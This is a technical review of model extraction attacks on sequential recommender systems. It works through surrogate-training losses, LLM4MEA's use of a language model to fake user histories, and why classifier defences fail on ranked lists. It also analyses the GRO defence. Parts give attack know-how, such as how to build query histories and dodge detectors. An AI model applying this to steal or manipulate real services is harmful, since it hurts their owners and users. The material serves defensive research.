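$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\max(0,\ s_{i+1}-s_i+m_1) + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\max(0,\ s_i^{\text{neg}}-s_i+m_2)$$

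The first sum penalises the surrogate when a listed item does not score at least the margin $m_1$ above the next one. The second penalises it when a listed item does not score at least $m_2$ above an unlisted one. Each term is a *hinge loss*, which falls to zero once the gap reaches the margin.

Suppose the target returns items 3, 1 and 5, in that order, and the surrogate scores them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. The surrogate scores an unlisted item 0.9, and we compare each of the three listed items with it. Both margins are 0.1.

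| What the surrogate should learn | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Item 3 above item 1 | 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.1 = −0.2 | 0 |
| Item 1 above item 5 | 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Item 3 above the unlisted item | 0.9 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Item 1 above the unlisted item | 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Item 5 above the unlisted item | 0.9 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.6 |

The loss is 2.2 in the summed form that Zhang, Chen and colleagues use, or 0.78 in the form that Yue and colleagues use, which averages each part. A training step lowers the unlisted item's score and raises the scores of items 3 and 1, with item 1 rising twice as much as item 3. Item 5's score doesn't change, because raising it above the unlisted item and lowering it below item 1 cancel out.

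The loss depends only on the order in which the target ranks the items. The target could have scored the three items 9.0, 8.9 and 0.1, or 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, and the attacker would see the same list and compute the same loss.

### How close the copies come

Yue and colleagues attacked three kinds of recommender. NARM is a recurrent network, which reads a history one item at a time. SASRec and BERT4Rec are transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. The table shows percentages averaged over the three, for surrogates with the same architecture as the target. The last column is for histories made of random items.

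| Dataset | Target's hit ratio@10 | Surrogate's hit ratio@10 | Agreement@10 | Agreement@10, random histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 81.4 | 80.2 | 66.7 | 53.6 |
| Steam | 84.8 | 80.1 | 69.7 | 56.3 |
| Beauty | 50.9 | 44.6 | 35.8 | 25.6 |

The surrogates recommended films almost as well as their targets, even though the two differed on a third of the items. An attacker who only wants a working recommender therefore needs less agreement with the target than one who wants an exact copy.

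Models trained on the Beauty dataset were the hardest to copy. The dataset has 54,542 products, and its users chose only nine each on average, compared with 166 for users in the film dataset. Agreement for SASRec was 65% when Yue and colleagues kept only users and products with at least five interactions, and 79% when they required at least eight. They conclude that models trained on denser data are easier to extract, but the filtering also shrinks the catalogue, which makes agreement easier to reach.

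The attacker does not have to know the target's architecture. Averaged over targets of all three kinds, NARM surrogates agreed with the target on 60% of the top ten items, compared with 55% for SASRec surrogates and 47% for BERT4Rec surrogates. *Data-Free Model Extraction for Black-box Recommender Systems via Graph Convolutions* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that surrogates built on graph convolutions, which pass information between connected users and items, work especially well.

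A copy also helps an attacker promote an item. Yue and colleagues used their surrogates to work out which items to add to a user's history so that the real recommender would rank a chosen product higher. They assume that the attacker can change this history, for example through malware. Adding two items per user on Steam raised the product's average NDCG@10 from 0.07 to 0.38. Against NARM, attacks planned on the surrogate were 95% as effective as attacks planned on the target for films, but only 56% as effective for Beauty, so a poorer copy does weaken this attack. The copy's quality seems to matter less when the attacker instead adds fake users to the training data, because attacks planned on the surrogates then worked about as well as those planned on the targets.

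### Better histories and fewer of them

Histories built from the target's own lists are not very realistic. *Sim4Rec* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that they contain too many popular items and often repeat items, sometimes consisting of a single item repeated throughout. Its attack lowers the probability of picking frequent and repeated items, and trains a generator on the resulting histories. The generator then learns to produce histories on which the surrogate and target disagree most, because the surrogate learns the most from these.

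Wang and colleagues also change the loss. Instead of comparing items in separate pairs, they maximise the probability that the surrogate's scores would produce the whole observed order. Like the pairwise loss, this uses only the order of the items. With 1,000 film histories and SASRec as both target and surrogate, agreement@10 was 72%, compared with 50% for the attack by Yue and colleagues. On Beauty, it was 24%, compared with 13%.

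A few real user histories also help the attacker. *Few-shot Model Extraction Attacks against Sequential Recommender Systems* (2024) studies an attacker who has a small part of the real data, such as 10% or less.

### A language model plays the user

*LLM4MEA* (Zhao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) replaces the random choice from each list with a choice by a language model, GPT-4o-mini. The model receives the titles of the recommended items and picks the ones that a user with consistent tastes might want. The attacker therefore needs to see the titles, which any shop has to display.

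To keep the prompt short, it includes only the first and last few items of a long history. Once the history is long enough, the model also writes a summary of the user's preferences, which guides its later choices. The attack shuffles each list before showing it because the model tends to pick items near the top. When the model was shown 100 unrelated products, 70% of its picks came from the first 30 positions.

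A recommender rarely suggests some of its items, so histories built from its lists miss much of the catalogue. Zhao and colleagues therefore add enough histories of random items to cover about 90% of the catalogue. For the Beauty dataset, this takes about 126,000 random picks, which would fill about half of the experiment's 5,000 histories if each holds 50 items.

They tested the attack on Beauty, Steam and Amazon Games, with the same three architectures and lists of 100 items. The table shows agreement@10 as a percentage.

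| Target and surrogate | Dataset | Random histories | Yue and colleagues | LLM4MEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NARM | Beauty | 63 | 32 | 64 |
| NARM | Games | 58 | 61 | 67 |
| NARM | Steam | 69 | 75 | 78 |
| SASRec | Beauty | 64 | 60 | 72 |
| SASRec | Games | 54 | 61 | 71 |
| SASRec | Steam | 72 | 76 | 81 |
| BERT4Rec | Beauty | 70 | 24 | 67 |
| BERT4Rec | Games | 56 | 47 | 51 |
| BERT4Rec | Steam | 58 | 73 | 75 |

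LLM4MEA did best in seven of the nine cases, more because of its added random histories than its language model. Its agreement averaged 69.7% with those histories and 59.5% without them, only three points above the attack by Yue and colleagues. Random histories alone averaged 62.7% and did best in the other two cases. For agreement at least, covering the catalogue seems to matter more than choosing items as a human would.

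Results for the same attack also vary greatly between papers. With the same number of random histories, attacks against BERT4Rec on Beauty reached 70% agreement here but 4% in the tests by Yue and colleagues. Judging the risk from a single paper could therefore mislead a defender.

Zhao and colleagues compared how often single items and pairs of neighbouring items occur in their artificial histories and in real ones. Compared with histories made by the method of Yue and colleagues, the divergence from real data was 65% lower for single items but only 5% lower for pairs, which reflect the order of a user's choices. The new histories should therefore be harder to detect than earlier ones, but the comparison does not show that they would pass as real.

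In tests on the Beauty dataset with lists of 10 to 200 items, longer lists produced better surrogates that agreed more with the target. Zhao and colleagues suggest that owners should return shorter lists, since few users look through 100 recommendations. Most published agreement figures come from lists of 100, so they probably overstate the danger to a service that shows only ten items.

One attack on NARM with Beauty data used 102 million language-model tokens. It took less than two hours and cost $7.69 when the model picked five items at a time, and would cost about $38 if it picked one at a time. These figures exclude querying the target and training the surrogate. An attacker could also use a small open model, since Mistral-7B reached 63% agreement in the same test and GPT-4o-mini reached 64%. The language model is therefore a negligible expense, and the harder part may be sending so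 many histories to a real service unnoticed.

### Trying to recover graded preferences

A list does not show whether the target preferred its first item to its second by a little or a lot. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, try to fill this gap with an assumption from psychology, that people pay less attention to items further down a list. They give the item at position $j$ the value $\alpha^{j-1}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and turn the values into probabilities with a softmax:

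$$p_j = \frac{\exp(\alpha^{j-1}/\tau)}{\sum_{t=1}^{k}\exp(\alpha^{t-1}/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how uneven the probabilities are. With the settings used, $\alpha = 0.97$ and $\tau = 0.5$, a list of three items always gets the probabilities 0.35, 0.33 and 0.31. In a list of 100, the first item gets nearly seven times the probability of the last. The surrogate learns to match these probabilities while minimising the hinge loss.

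The method gives the attacker a training signal that covers the whole list at once and weights the top more heavily. It does not recover the target's actual scores, because the probabilities depend only on position. They are the same whether the target scores its first item far above the others or only slightly above them.

This signal improved the copies, with average agreement@10 over three datasets and three architectures at 62.7%, compared with 57.4% for the attack by Yue and colleagues. The true gain is uncertain, because four of the nine sets of results for the older attack are identical to those published in 2021, even though the targets differed. In a fifth set, agreement is 60.7% where the 2021 paper has 66.7%, which looks like a copying error that favours the new attack.

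For NARM on films, raising $\alpha$ from 0.7 to 0.97 increased agreement@10 by about a tenth, to 75.7%. At 0.7 the values almost vanish after ten positions, so the surrogate is trained on nearly identical values for the other 90 items. This suggests the lower part of the list contains useful information, in line with the effect of list length in *LLM4MEA*.

Recommenders that describe the user's history in a written prompt and ask a language model for the next item are also exposed. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker sees some real histories but neither the prompt nor any token probabilities. The attacker swaps or deletes items in these histories, asks the target to make a recommendation from each altered version, and trains a surrogate on the answers. A second language model proposes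 and refines candidate prompts until one predicts the users' next choices well, and the surrogate uses that prompt in place of the hidden one.

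## Whether the classifier defences transfer to recommenders

Zhang, Chen and colleagues argue that the classifier defences do not suit recommender systems. They name Reverse Sigmoid, MAD, Adaptive Misinformation and PRADA, and their argument has four premises:

1. Recommenders return ranked lists, while Reverse Sigmoid and MAD assume that the attacker sees class probabilities.
2. A ranked list cannot be differentiated, so the owner cannot use gradients to work out which change would hurt the attacker most.
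3. "Out-of-distribution" is hard to define for a sequence of items that a user has chosen.
4. Real users behave so irregularly that an owner can hardly tell an attacker's queries from theirs.

The paper gives these reasons for designing a new defence but does not test them. Its experiments compare the new defence with leaving the list unchanged, shuffling it and reversing it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran none of the four classifier defences on a recommender, so the reasons have to be checked against the defences' formulas and research on unusual users.

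### The owner still has a score for every item

Customers don't see a recommender's probabilities, but its owner can still use them. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Sequential Recommendations with Sparse Prior-Regularized Objective* (2026) reports that developers now usually train sequential recommenders with softmax cross-entropy, as they do classifiers. Softmax gives every item in the catalogue a probability above zero, even the irrelevant ones. The owner is therefore in much the same position as the owner of a classifier that returns only top labels.

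Some recommenders produce numbers that only look like probabilities. Scoring a million items at every training step takes too much memory, so developers often compare each item a user chose with a few random items the user did not choose. *gSASRec* (Petrov and Macdonald, 2023) shows that this makes a model overconfident. For one film viewer, the recommender SASRec gave each of its top 25 films a probability of almost 1, although only one film could come next. Its probabilities for the whole catalogue added up to 338.

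Petrov and Macdonald also derive the size of the error. If a user would choose an item next with probability $P$, and the catalogue has $|I|$ items, SASRec learns

$$\hat p = \frac{P|I| - P}{P|I| - 2P + 1}$$

In a catalogue of 3,416 films, a film with a true probability of 1% gets a score of 0.97. The scores still rank the films correctly, but a defence that treats them as probabilities would go wrong. With the corrected loss that Petrov and Macdonald propose, one viewer's scores added up to 1.06, close to the total of 1 expected of probabilities.

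### A list changes only when the order changes

If a defence alters the scores but leaves every item's rank unchanged, the attacker receives the same list and the defence has no effect. If it changes the order at the top, every user with the same history as the attacker also receives the altered list.

Classifier defences can hinder attackers without harming many customers, because those customers need only the top label, while the attacker trains on the whole vector. The order-preserving noise that Lee and colleagues tried hurt the surrogates of some classifiers, but it would have no effect in a recommender because the order of the list would stay the same. Visible changes to the list do hinder attackers, but they also make the service worse for users. *Model Stealing Attack against Recommender System* (2023) replaced part of each list with popular items, which made extraction harder and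 the recommendations worse.

Few users look through 100 recommendations, but an attacker trains on all of them. An owner could therefore leave the first ten items unchanged and falsify the other 90, which is the closest equivalent to an accuracy-preserving defence. As with classifiers, the attacker can discard the false part, so this protects the model no better than returning only ten items.

### Reverse Sigmoid promotes the least relevant items

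Lee and colleagues wrote their formula for classifiers, and Orekondy and colleagues wrote MAD for classifiers too. The calculations below, which are in neither paper, apply the two formulas to a recommender's probabilities.

The next table uses the Reverse Sigmoid settings from the earlier examples, $\beta = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, on six items from a large catalogue. It omits the final normalisation, which multiplies every number by the same factor and so does not change their order.

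| Honest probability | Honest order | After Reverse Sigmoid | New order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.150 | 5 |
| 0.03 | 2 | 0.147 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.160 | 4 |
| 0.001 | 4 | 0.210 | 3 |
| 0.0001 | 5 | 0.254 | 2 |
| 0.00001 | 6 | 0.286 | 1 |

Reverse Sigmoid keeps the right label on top when one class dominates, but it is unusual for one item to dominate when there are thousands to choose from. With these settings, an item needs a probability of about 0.25 to stay ahead of one at 0.00001, so the user would see the least suitable items first.

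A smaller $\beta$ does not produce a useful compromise. Suppose the hundredth item has a probability of 0.001 and the least likely item in the catalogue has 0.00001. For any $\beta$ up to about 0.009, the top 100 items stay in the same order. Just above that value, the least likely item in the catalogue enters the list. Because the curve falls before it rises, only items with probabilities near zero can overtake the hundredth.

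The owner could instead apply the formula only to the 100 listed items and sort them again. With the settings in the table, all items with probabilities below about 0.03 would then appear in reverse order. This is close to the reversed lists that Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested. On the Steam data, surrogates trained on reversed lists recommended games at least as well as the defended target. A likely reason is that reversing a list does not change which items are on it, so the attacker still learns to rank those items above the rest.

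### MAD plants one false item

MAD mixes the honest answer with a vector that gives a single item, $j$, probability 1. All the other items shrink by the same factor and keep their order, so only item $j$ can move up. If $p_1$ is the highest honest probability, item $j$ takes first place when its weight $\alpha$ satisfies

$$\alpha > \frac{p_1 - p_j}{1 + p_1 - p_j}$$

With $p_1 = 0.05$ and $p_j$ close to zero, moving item $j$ to first place requires a weight of about 0.048. If the hundredth item has a probability of 0.001, any weight below about 0.001 leaves the list unchanged. A weight between those two values puts item $j$ on the list, but below first place.

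For an unlikely item, $\alpha$ is about half the limit $\varepsilon$ on the total change. A limit of 0.1 is therefore enough to put the false item first, and raising it to 1.0 would not alter the list further. On a classifier, by contrast, many of the useful limits were just below 1.

At its strongest, MAD gives the attacker one false item followed by 99 true ones in the right order. The attacker's loss compares 99 pairs of neighbouring items, only one of which is wrong. An attacker who knows about the defence can delete the first item from every list and train on the rest. Honest users are affected more, because the false item is the first thing they see. If the item they want was ranked first, it drops to second, and their NDCG falls from 1 to 0.63.

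GRAD², the later version of prediction poisoning, would change more of the list. It takes probability from the items that are least valuable to the defence until it has removed $\varepsilon/2$ in total. With a limit of 0.5 and no item above 0.05, it has to reduce the probabilities of at least five items to zero, and those items drop off the list if they were on it. This would mislead the attacker more than a single false item does, but it would also harm users more.

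Both methods also miscalculate the attacker's training step, because they assume that every returned probability affects it. When the attacker sees only a list, a small change in a probability has no effect unless it moves one item above another.

### Difficult calculations are not impossible ones

A ranked list is non-differentiable because its order changes in sudden jumps. Raising an item's score from 0.50 to 0.51 usually leaves the list unchanged, so the derivative is zero and the owner can't use it to tell which way to adjust the score.

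MAD does not need that derivative. The solver that Orekondy and colleagues designed tries candidate answers one at a time and keeps the most damaging. An owner could do the same with lists by calculating the training step that a stand-in model would take on each candidate and comparing it with the step it would take on the honest list. This only requires the stand-in's loss to be differentiable with respect to its own parameters, which it is.

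The number of candidates is a more serious obstacle. There are more than $10^{352}$ ordered lists of 100 films from a catalogue of 3,416, so the owner can try only a tiny share. Even MAD's original search, with one candidate per class, would be slow. It takes about 3.2 milliseconds per class on Caltech256, and at that rate one answer would take 11 seconds for the film catalogue and three minutes for the 54,542 products in the Beauty dataset. For the 1.27 million items in Gowalla, another dataset that Petrov and Macdonald used, it would take more than an hour. These are rough estimates because the rate comes from image networks, but few users would wait even a few seconds.

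An owner can reduce the computation by considering only a few hundred items, or by moving the calculation into training, as InI did for classifiers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues get around the missing derivative by representing the list as a matrix. Their formula for the defence has the same bi-level form as prediction poisoning, with a stand-in for the attacker's surrogate. The second premise is therefore a reason to redesign MAD, but it does not rule out prediction poisoning for lists.

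### Low confidence is normal for honest users

Adaptive Misinformation gives a false answer when the target model's highest probability is below a threshold. Kariyappa and Qureshi could rely on this test because their image classifiers were usually confident about honest queries. A recommender with well-calibrated probabilities will seldom give any one of several thousand films a 70% chance of being chosen next, so a threshold of 0.7 would give nearly every honest user a false list. An overconfident recommender such as SASRec would seldom give attackers a false list, because its highest probability is close to 1 for their queries too.

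The owner could choose a much lower threshold for a calibrated model, but this works only if the model is less confident about attackers' histories than about real users' histories. It may well be less confident about histories made of random items. But the method of Yue and colleagues takes every item after the first from a list that the model returned, so the model could be as confident about these histories as about real ones.

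Outlier exposure might help against attackers who send random histories. The owner would generate many such histories and train the recommender to give every item the same probability when it receives one. The order of the recommended list would then depend on tiny differences between scores, so an attacker would probably learn little from it. This training has no obvious effect against attackers who send histories that resemble real ones.

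The false answers are easier to produce in a recommender than in a classifier. Kariyappa and Qureshi train a second network to avoid the right class. With ten classes, a network that divides its probability evenly has a loss of 0.105, which training can reduce, but with 3,416 films the loss is already 0.0003. So few items are right that almost any list is wrong, and the owner could return random items instead of training a second network. An honest user who gets such a list by mistake sees poor suggestions, which is usually less harmful than a wrong medical diagnosis.

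### PRADA meets histories that grow one item at a time

PRADA, by Juuti and colleagues, requires a meaningful distance between inputs, and it requires honest clients' distances to follow a bell curve. Zhang, Chen and colleagues are wrong to describe it as a detector of out-of-distribution queries, so the difficulty of defining "out-of-distribution" is not an objection to it.

One simple distance between two histories is the number of items that must be added or removed to turn one into the other. An honest user's history grows by one item at a time, so each query is a distance of 1 from the previous one. PRADA compares a query only with earlier ones that received the same top recommendation, so some recorded distances would be larger. Most would still be whole numbers close to 1, so their distribution would be far from a bell curve.

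An attacker who extends a history item by item produces the same pattern as an honest user. PRADA would therefore flag both or neither, depending on its alarm threshold. The sequences of traffic-sign photographs caused false alarms for a similar reason.

PRADA also tests an account only after recording more than 100 distances for it. Users in the Steam dataset have chosen only 12.6 games on average, so PRADA would never test most of them, or a fake account with a history of 50 items. Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave their attacker 3,000 histories. An ordinary shopping site has one history per account, so the attacker would need about 3,000 accounts, and PRADA would examine each one separately.

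The owner could replace the simple distance with the distance between the vectors that the recommender computes for each history. The owner could also drop the bell curve and compare a whole window of queries with past queries from honest users, as Liu, Guo and Dong did for text. Their method needs only a way to turn each query into a vector, but they did not test it on recommenders.

### Unusual histories are common

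The third premise is too strong if it means that nobody can define an out-of-distribution sequence. *AP-OOD* (2026) defines an out-of-distribution input to a language model as a sequence that deviates considerably from the distribution of normal ones. A detector scores each sequence and compares the score with a threshold. A history is also a sequence of symbols from a fixed vocabulary, so the same definition applies, but the owner still needs a score that separates attackers from customers.

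Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligent Model Update Strategy for Sequential Recommendation*, built a working detector for a different purpose. Their recommender runs on the user's device and can request new parameters from a central server when the user's behaviour changes. Requesting them after every click wastes bandwidth, so a small network compares the current clicks with those at the last update and predicts whether the old parameters will now give a wrong recommendation. The network is trained on past clicks and needs no extra labels. A second component measures the model's uncertainty about the current behaviour. With only 3% of the usual requests, the hit ratio@20 stayed at 0.6478.

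Lv and colleagues sorted the items in three datasets into 50 groups and found that users typically chose items from only 10 to 15 groups. A history of 50 random items would cover about 32 groups if the groups were equally large. Counting groups might therefore expose attacks that use random items, although it would work less well with short histories or very unequal groups. It would probably miss an attacker who picks items to fit a consistent taste, as in LLM4MEA.

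*Disentangled Interest Network for Out-of-Distribution CTR Prediction* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the fourth premise. On a video service, about 60% of users changed how often they clicked on popular videos by more than 0.1 between the training and evaluation periods. Only 40% of the data could count as coming from the same distribution as before. An alarm that reacted to every such change would mostly flag honest users.

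Researchers who study out-of-distribution users usually want to serve them better. For example, *Dual Test-time Training for Out-of-distribution Recommender System* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) updates the model after deployment so that it adapts to new behaviour. Adaptive Misinformation would give the same users false recommendations. Irregular behaviour therefore makes false alarms likely, but this does not mean that attackers look like honest users.

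### What research on fake profiles adds

In a *shilling attack*, someone creates fake users to influence what a recommender learns, usually to promote a product. The results of research on detecting these fake users are evidence against the claim that artificial behaviour is indistinguishable from real behaviour.

*LoRec* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier detectors. GraphRfi assumes fake users are unpredictable, so it compares each user's behaviour with the recommender's predictions. RAdabst is trained on fake profiles that its designers generated with known attack methods. Detectors trained this way can fail when the attack method changes. Those trained on "Bandwagon" attacks, which follow fixed rules, protected recommenders better against that attack but failed against "DP" attacks, which use a model's predictions to design the fake behaviour.

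GraphRfi's assumption would also fail against the extraction attack by Yue and colleagues, which likewise picks items that the recommender has just suggested. An owner might instead treat a history full of choices from positions 50 to 100 as suspicious, because this attacker picks at random from all 100 positions, while people rarely look that far down a list. But the attacker could easily avoid this by choosing from the top.

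LoRec is designed to detect kinds of fake user that were not in its training data. For each item in a user's history, it combines a vector for that item with a vector for the recommender's prediction at that point. A small network turns these combined vectors into a probability that the user is fake. A language model also estimates, from the items' titles and categories, how likely the user is to be a fraudster, and training brings the two estimates closer together. LoRec then gives suspicious users less weight when training the recommender, which made recommenders more robust against several types of attack.

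Later detectors use other clues. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SemanticShield*, first screen users with lightweight behavioural tests, then have a language model check whether the titles and descriptions of their chosen items fit together. The method worked against six kinds of attack and also against previously unseen kinds. *Unbiased Rectification for Sequential Recommender Systems Under Fake Orders* (2026) looks for single fake purchases inside a history. It checks whether an item's popularity is unusual, whether the item disrupts the pattern around it, and whether purchase patterns and item descriptions lead to different predictions. But attackers are improving too. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a coordinated group of AI agents made representative detectors less effective.

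These results do not carry over directly to extraction, for three reasons. Shilling profiles have to promote something, so many share a target item, while extraction histories need no common item. A shilling detector can also examine the full dataset before the next round of training, but an extraction detector has to act before the attacker has collected enough lists. Finally, a false alarm in LoRec only reduces one person's influence on the model, while a false alarm in Adaptive Misinformation spoils that person's recommendations.

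Extraction histories leave some traces. Zhao and colleagues compared pairs of consecutive items in LLM4MEA histories with those in real histories, and found that they diverged only 16% less than pairs in random histories did. But they measured this across 5,000 histories pooled together. A single history of 50 items has only 49 such pairs, which is little evidence in a catalogue of thousands of items. The owner also does not know which accounts belong to the same attacker, so cannot pool their histories.

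Catching only the crude histories could still be worthwhile. Much of LLM4MEA's agreement with the target comes from the random histories it adds, so an owner who recognised and blocked those would remove some of the attacker's most useful data. *Few-shot Model Extraction Attacks against Sequential Recommender Systems* (2024) listed the detection of abnormal users as future work.

### A verdict on each defence

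The conclusion that Reverse Sigmoid and MAD do not transfer follows from their formulas and does not depend on how any particular recommender behaves. The case against the two detection methods is weaker because it depends on how honest and artificial histories differ in practice, so an experiment with a better score or distance could change that conclusion.

| Defence | Used unchanged on a recommender | What an owner could adapt |
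|---|---|---|
| Reverse Sigmoid | Fails: it leaves the list alone or promotes the least relevant items | Very little |
| MAD | Fails: it plants at most one false item and is too slow for large catalogues | The aim of misdirecting a stand-in's training, with lists in place of probabilities |
| Adaptive Misinformation | Runs, but its confidence test is unlikely to catch realistic histories | False lists for suspicious users, combined with a better detector |
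| PRADA | Unsuitable: honest histories break its bell-curve assumption, and most accounts are too short to test | Judging several queries together, with a learned distance and across accounts |

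## Defences designed for ranked lists

Gradient-based Ranking Optimization (GRO) trains a recommender to return lists that mislead a surrogate. Zhang, Chen and colleagues present it as the first defence against the extraction of recommender systems. Like MAD, it optimises for the outputs that would most damage the surrogate's training, but it changes the order of items instead of their probabilities. All the extra computation happens during training, so the recommender responds as quickly as before.

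### How GRO works

The owner trains the target together with a stand-in for the attacker's model, using the same architecture and the same real user histories for both. The stand-in learns to reproduce the target's lists using the pairwise ranking loss that an attacker would use. For each history, GRO then computes which items the target should have listed to make that loss larger.

In a catalogue of five items, the target returns items 3, 1 and 5. The stand-in's scores for items 1 to 5 are $S = (0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.4)$. The loss uses item 2 as the unlisted item, and both margins are 0.1.

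1. Write the list as a *swap matrix* $A$, with one row per position and one column per item. An entry is 1 if that item holds that position, and 0 otherwise:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&1&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

2. Multiply $A$ by $S$. The result, $s = (0.5, 0.2, 0.4)$, contains the stand-in's scores in the order of the target's list.
3. Compute the stand-in's ranking loss from these scores. Here it is 2.2, as in the earlier example with the same numbers.
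4. Treat the entries of $A$ as if they could vary continuously, and take the gradient of the loss with respect to each of them. A positive value means that raising the entry would raise the loss.
5. Build a second matrix, $A'$, by writing 1 at the largest gradient in each row and 0 everywhere else.
6. Train the target to move its list towards $A'$.

The last step uses the *swap loss*. With $T$ for the target's own scores, $A_i$ for row $i$ of $A$, and a margin $m_{\text{swap}}$, it is

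$$L_{\text{swap}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \max\big(0,\ (A_i - A'_i)\,T + m_{\text{swap}}\big)$$

The product $A_iT$ is the target's score for the item it ranked $i$-th, and $A'_iT$ is its score for the item that $A'$ places $i$-th. The target incurs a penalty until $A'_iT$ exceeds $A_iT$ by the margin.

GRO uses the gradient in step 4 only to choose which items to compare. It then computes the swap loss from the target's scores, which are differentiable. It therefore never needs the derivative of the ranked list, which doesn't exist.

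The two models train together on the joint loss

$$L = L_{\text{target}} + L_{\text{stand-in}} + \lambda L_{\text{swap}}$$

$L_{\text{target}}$ is the recommender's usual loss, such as cross-entropy, and keeps the recommendations useful. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. Because the extra gradients slow training, Zhang, Chen and colleagues first train the target normally until it stops improving, then switch GRO on. They discard the stand-in when training ends.

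### Why the second matrix repeats itself

Zhang, Chen and colleagues note that $A'$ may put one item in several positions at once, which no real list can do. A short calculation, which is not in their paper, shows that this is nearly unavoidable. The loss depends on $A$ only through the scores $s_i = \sum_j A_{ij}S_j$, so by the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}} = g_i\,S_j, \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i}$$

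Each row of the gradient is therefore a single number, $g_i$, times the same list of stand-in scores. The largest entry in the row belongs to the item with the highest score if $g_i$ is positive, and to the item with the lowest score if $g_i$ is negative. Another item can have the largest entry only if scores are tied or $g_i$ is zero.

In the example, a training step raises item 1's score twice as much as item 3's and leaves item 5's unchanged, so $g_1 = -1$, $g_2 = -2$ and $g_3 = 0$.

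| Position | Item in the list | $g_i$ | Row of the gradient | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1 | (−0.2, −0.9, −0.5, −0.1, −0.4) | Item 4 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | (−0.4, −1.8, −1.0, −0.2, −0.8) | Item 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | Tie |

The first two rows both use item 4, which has the lowest stand-in score. Suppose the target's own scores are (0.6, 0.3, 0.8, 0.1, 0.5) and the swap margin is 0.1. The first row then adds 0.8 to the sum in the swap loss, and the second adds 0.6. A step against the gradient lowers items 3 and 1 by equal amounts and raises item 4 by twice as much, because both rows use it.

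If item 4 eventually reaches first place and the others keep their order, the list becomes 4, 3, 1, and the stand-in's loss rises from 2.2 to 2.7. The paper says that a list equal to $A'$ would maximise this loss, but a gradient predicts only the effect of small changes, and swapping an item is a large change. With item 2 still unlisted, the order 4, 1, 5 would give a higher loss of 2.8.

The repetition is worse for longer lists. Early in training, the stand-in's scores may all lie within the margins of each other, which makes $g_i$ negative for every position except the last. In a list of 100, $A'$ then selects the lowest-scored item 99 times. Once the stand-in reproduces a list with all the required margins, every $g_i$ is zero, and GRO has no signal to use for that history.

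GRO could therefore also need less computation than its description suggests. For the largest film catalogue in the experiments, a swap matrix with 100 rows has 1.8 million entries per history, but the owner can build $A'$ from only the 100 values of $g_i$ and the items with the highest and lowest stand-in scores.

### What the lemma says

Zhang, Chen and colleagues state a lemma for a target trained until the swap loss, with no margin, is zero. The target's list then has each item from $A'$ in the position where it first appears in $A'$. Other items, mostly from the original list, fill the positions where $A'$ repeats an item. The researchers conclude that GRO trains the target to produce the misleading order while preserving as much of the old order as possible.

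As stated, the lemma is slightly too strong. If $A'$ gives items 4, 4 and 2 in its first three rows, the list 4, 2, 5 has a swap loss of zero, because no listed item outscores the one that $A'$ gives for its position. But item 2 is second in that list, and under the lemma it should be third. Zero loss guarantees only that an item in row $i$ of $A'$ ranks $i$-th or higher. The lemma does hold for the rows before the first repeat in $A'$, and the published proof works through only the first two rows.

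Since $A'$ contains so few distinct items, even perfect training would fix only one or two places, usually at the top, and leave the rest of the list largely unchanged. MAD would have a similar effect on a recommender. In practice, $L_{\text{target}}$ opposes the swap loss, which is therefore unlikely to reach zero, and the swap loss's effect on the shared parameters could disturb other items too.

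### The experiments

Zhang, Chen and colleagues protected a Bert4Rec recommender on three datasets: MovieLens-1M with 3,416 films, MovieLens-20M with 18,345 films, and Steam with 13,046 games. The attacker used the method of Yue and colleagues to build 3,000 artificial histories from the target's lists of 100 items, then trained another Bert4Rec on those lists. The researchers compared GRO with two simple defences. "Random" shuffles the 100 items before returning them, and "Reverse" returns them in the opposite order.

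On both MovieLens datasets, GRO preserved more of the target model's utility than shuffling or reversing the ranked list, and it also produced the worst surrogates. On Steam, GRO reduced utility slightly more than the other two defences, but it made the surrogates much worse, while the other two gave almost no protection.

The results held when the attacker trained a NARM surrogate while the stand-in remained a Bert4Rec. They also held for other numbers of histories on MovieLens-1M. With 1,000 histories, Reverse degraded the surrogate about as much as GRO did, but it degraded the target far more. With 5,000 histories, Reverse no longer protected the target, while GRO still did.

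The paper shows these results in charts without printing the values, so it is hard to compare how much protection the defence gives with what other defences achieve. It measures how well the surrogates recommend, using hit ratio and NDCG, but not how often their recommendations match the target's.

### What users lose

Published figures for how much GRO worsens users' recommendations come from a later paper, *Watermarking Recommender Systems* (2024). Zhang, Long and colleagues, who include all four designers of GRO, trained Bert4Rec with GRO's official code as a comparison for their own method. The table shows hit ratios in per cent, with the hidden item ranked against the whole catalogue.

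| Dataset | Hit ratio@1, no defence | With GRO | Hit ratio@10, no defence | With GRO | Hit ratio@100, no defence | With GRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 3.65 | 2.58 | 20.16 | 18.08 | 60.60 | 58.83 |
| MovieLens-20M | 2.80 | 2.26 | 14.96 | 13.95 | 47.05 | 45.79 |
| Steam | 12.13 | 11.99 | 19.93 | 19.87 | 43.72 | 42.92 |
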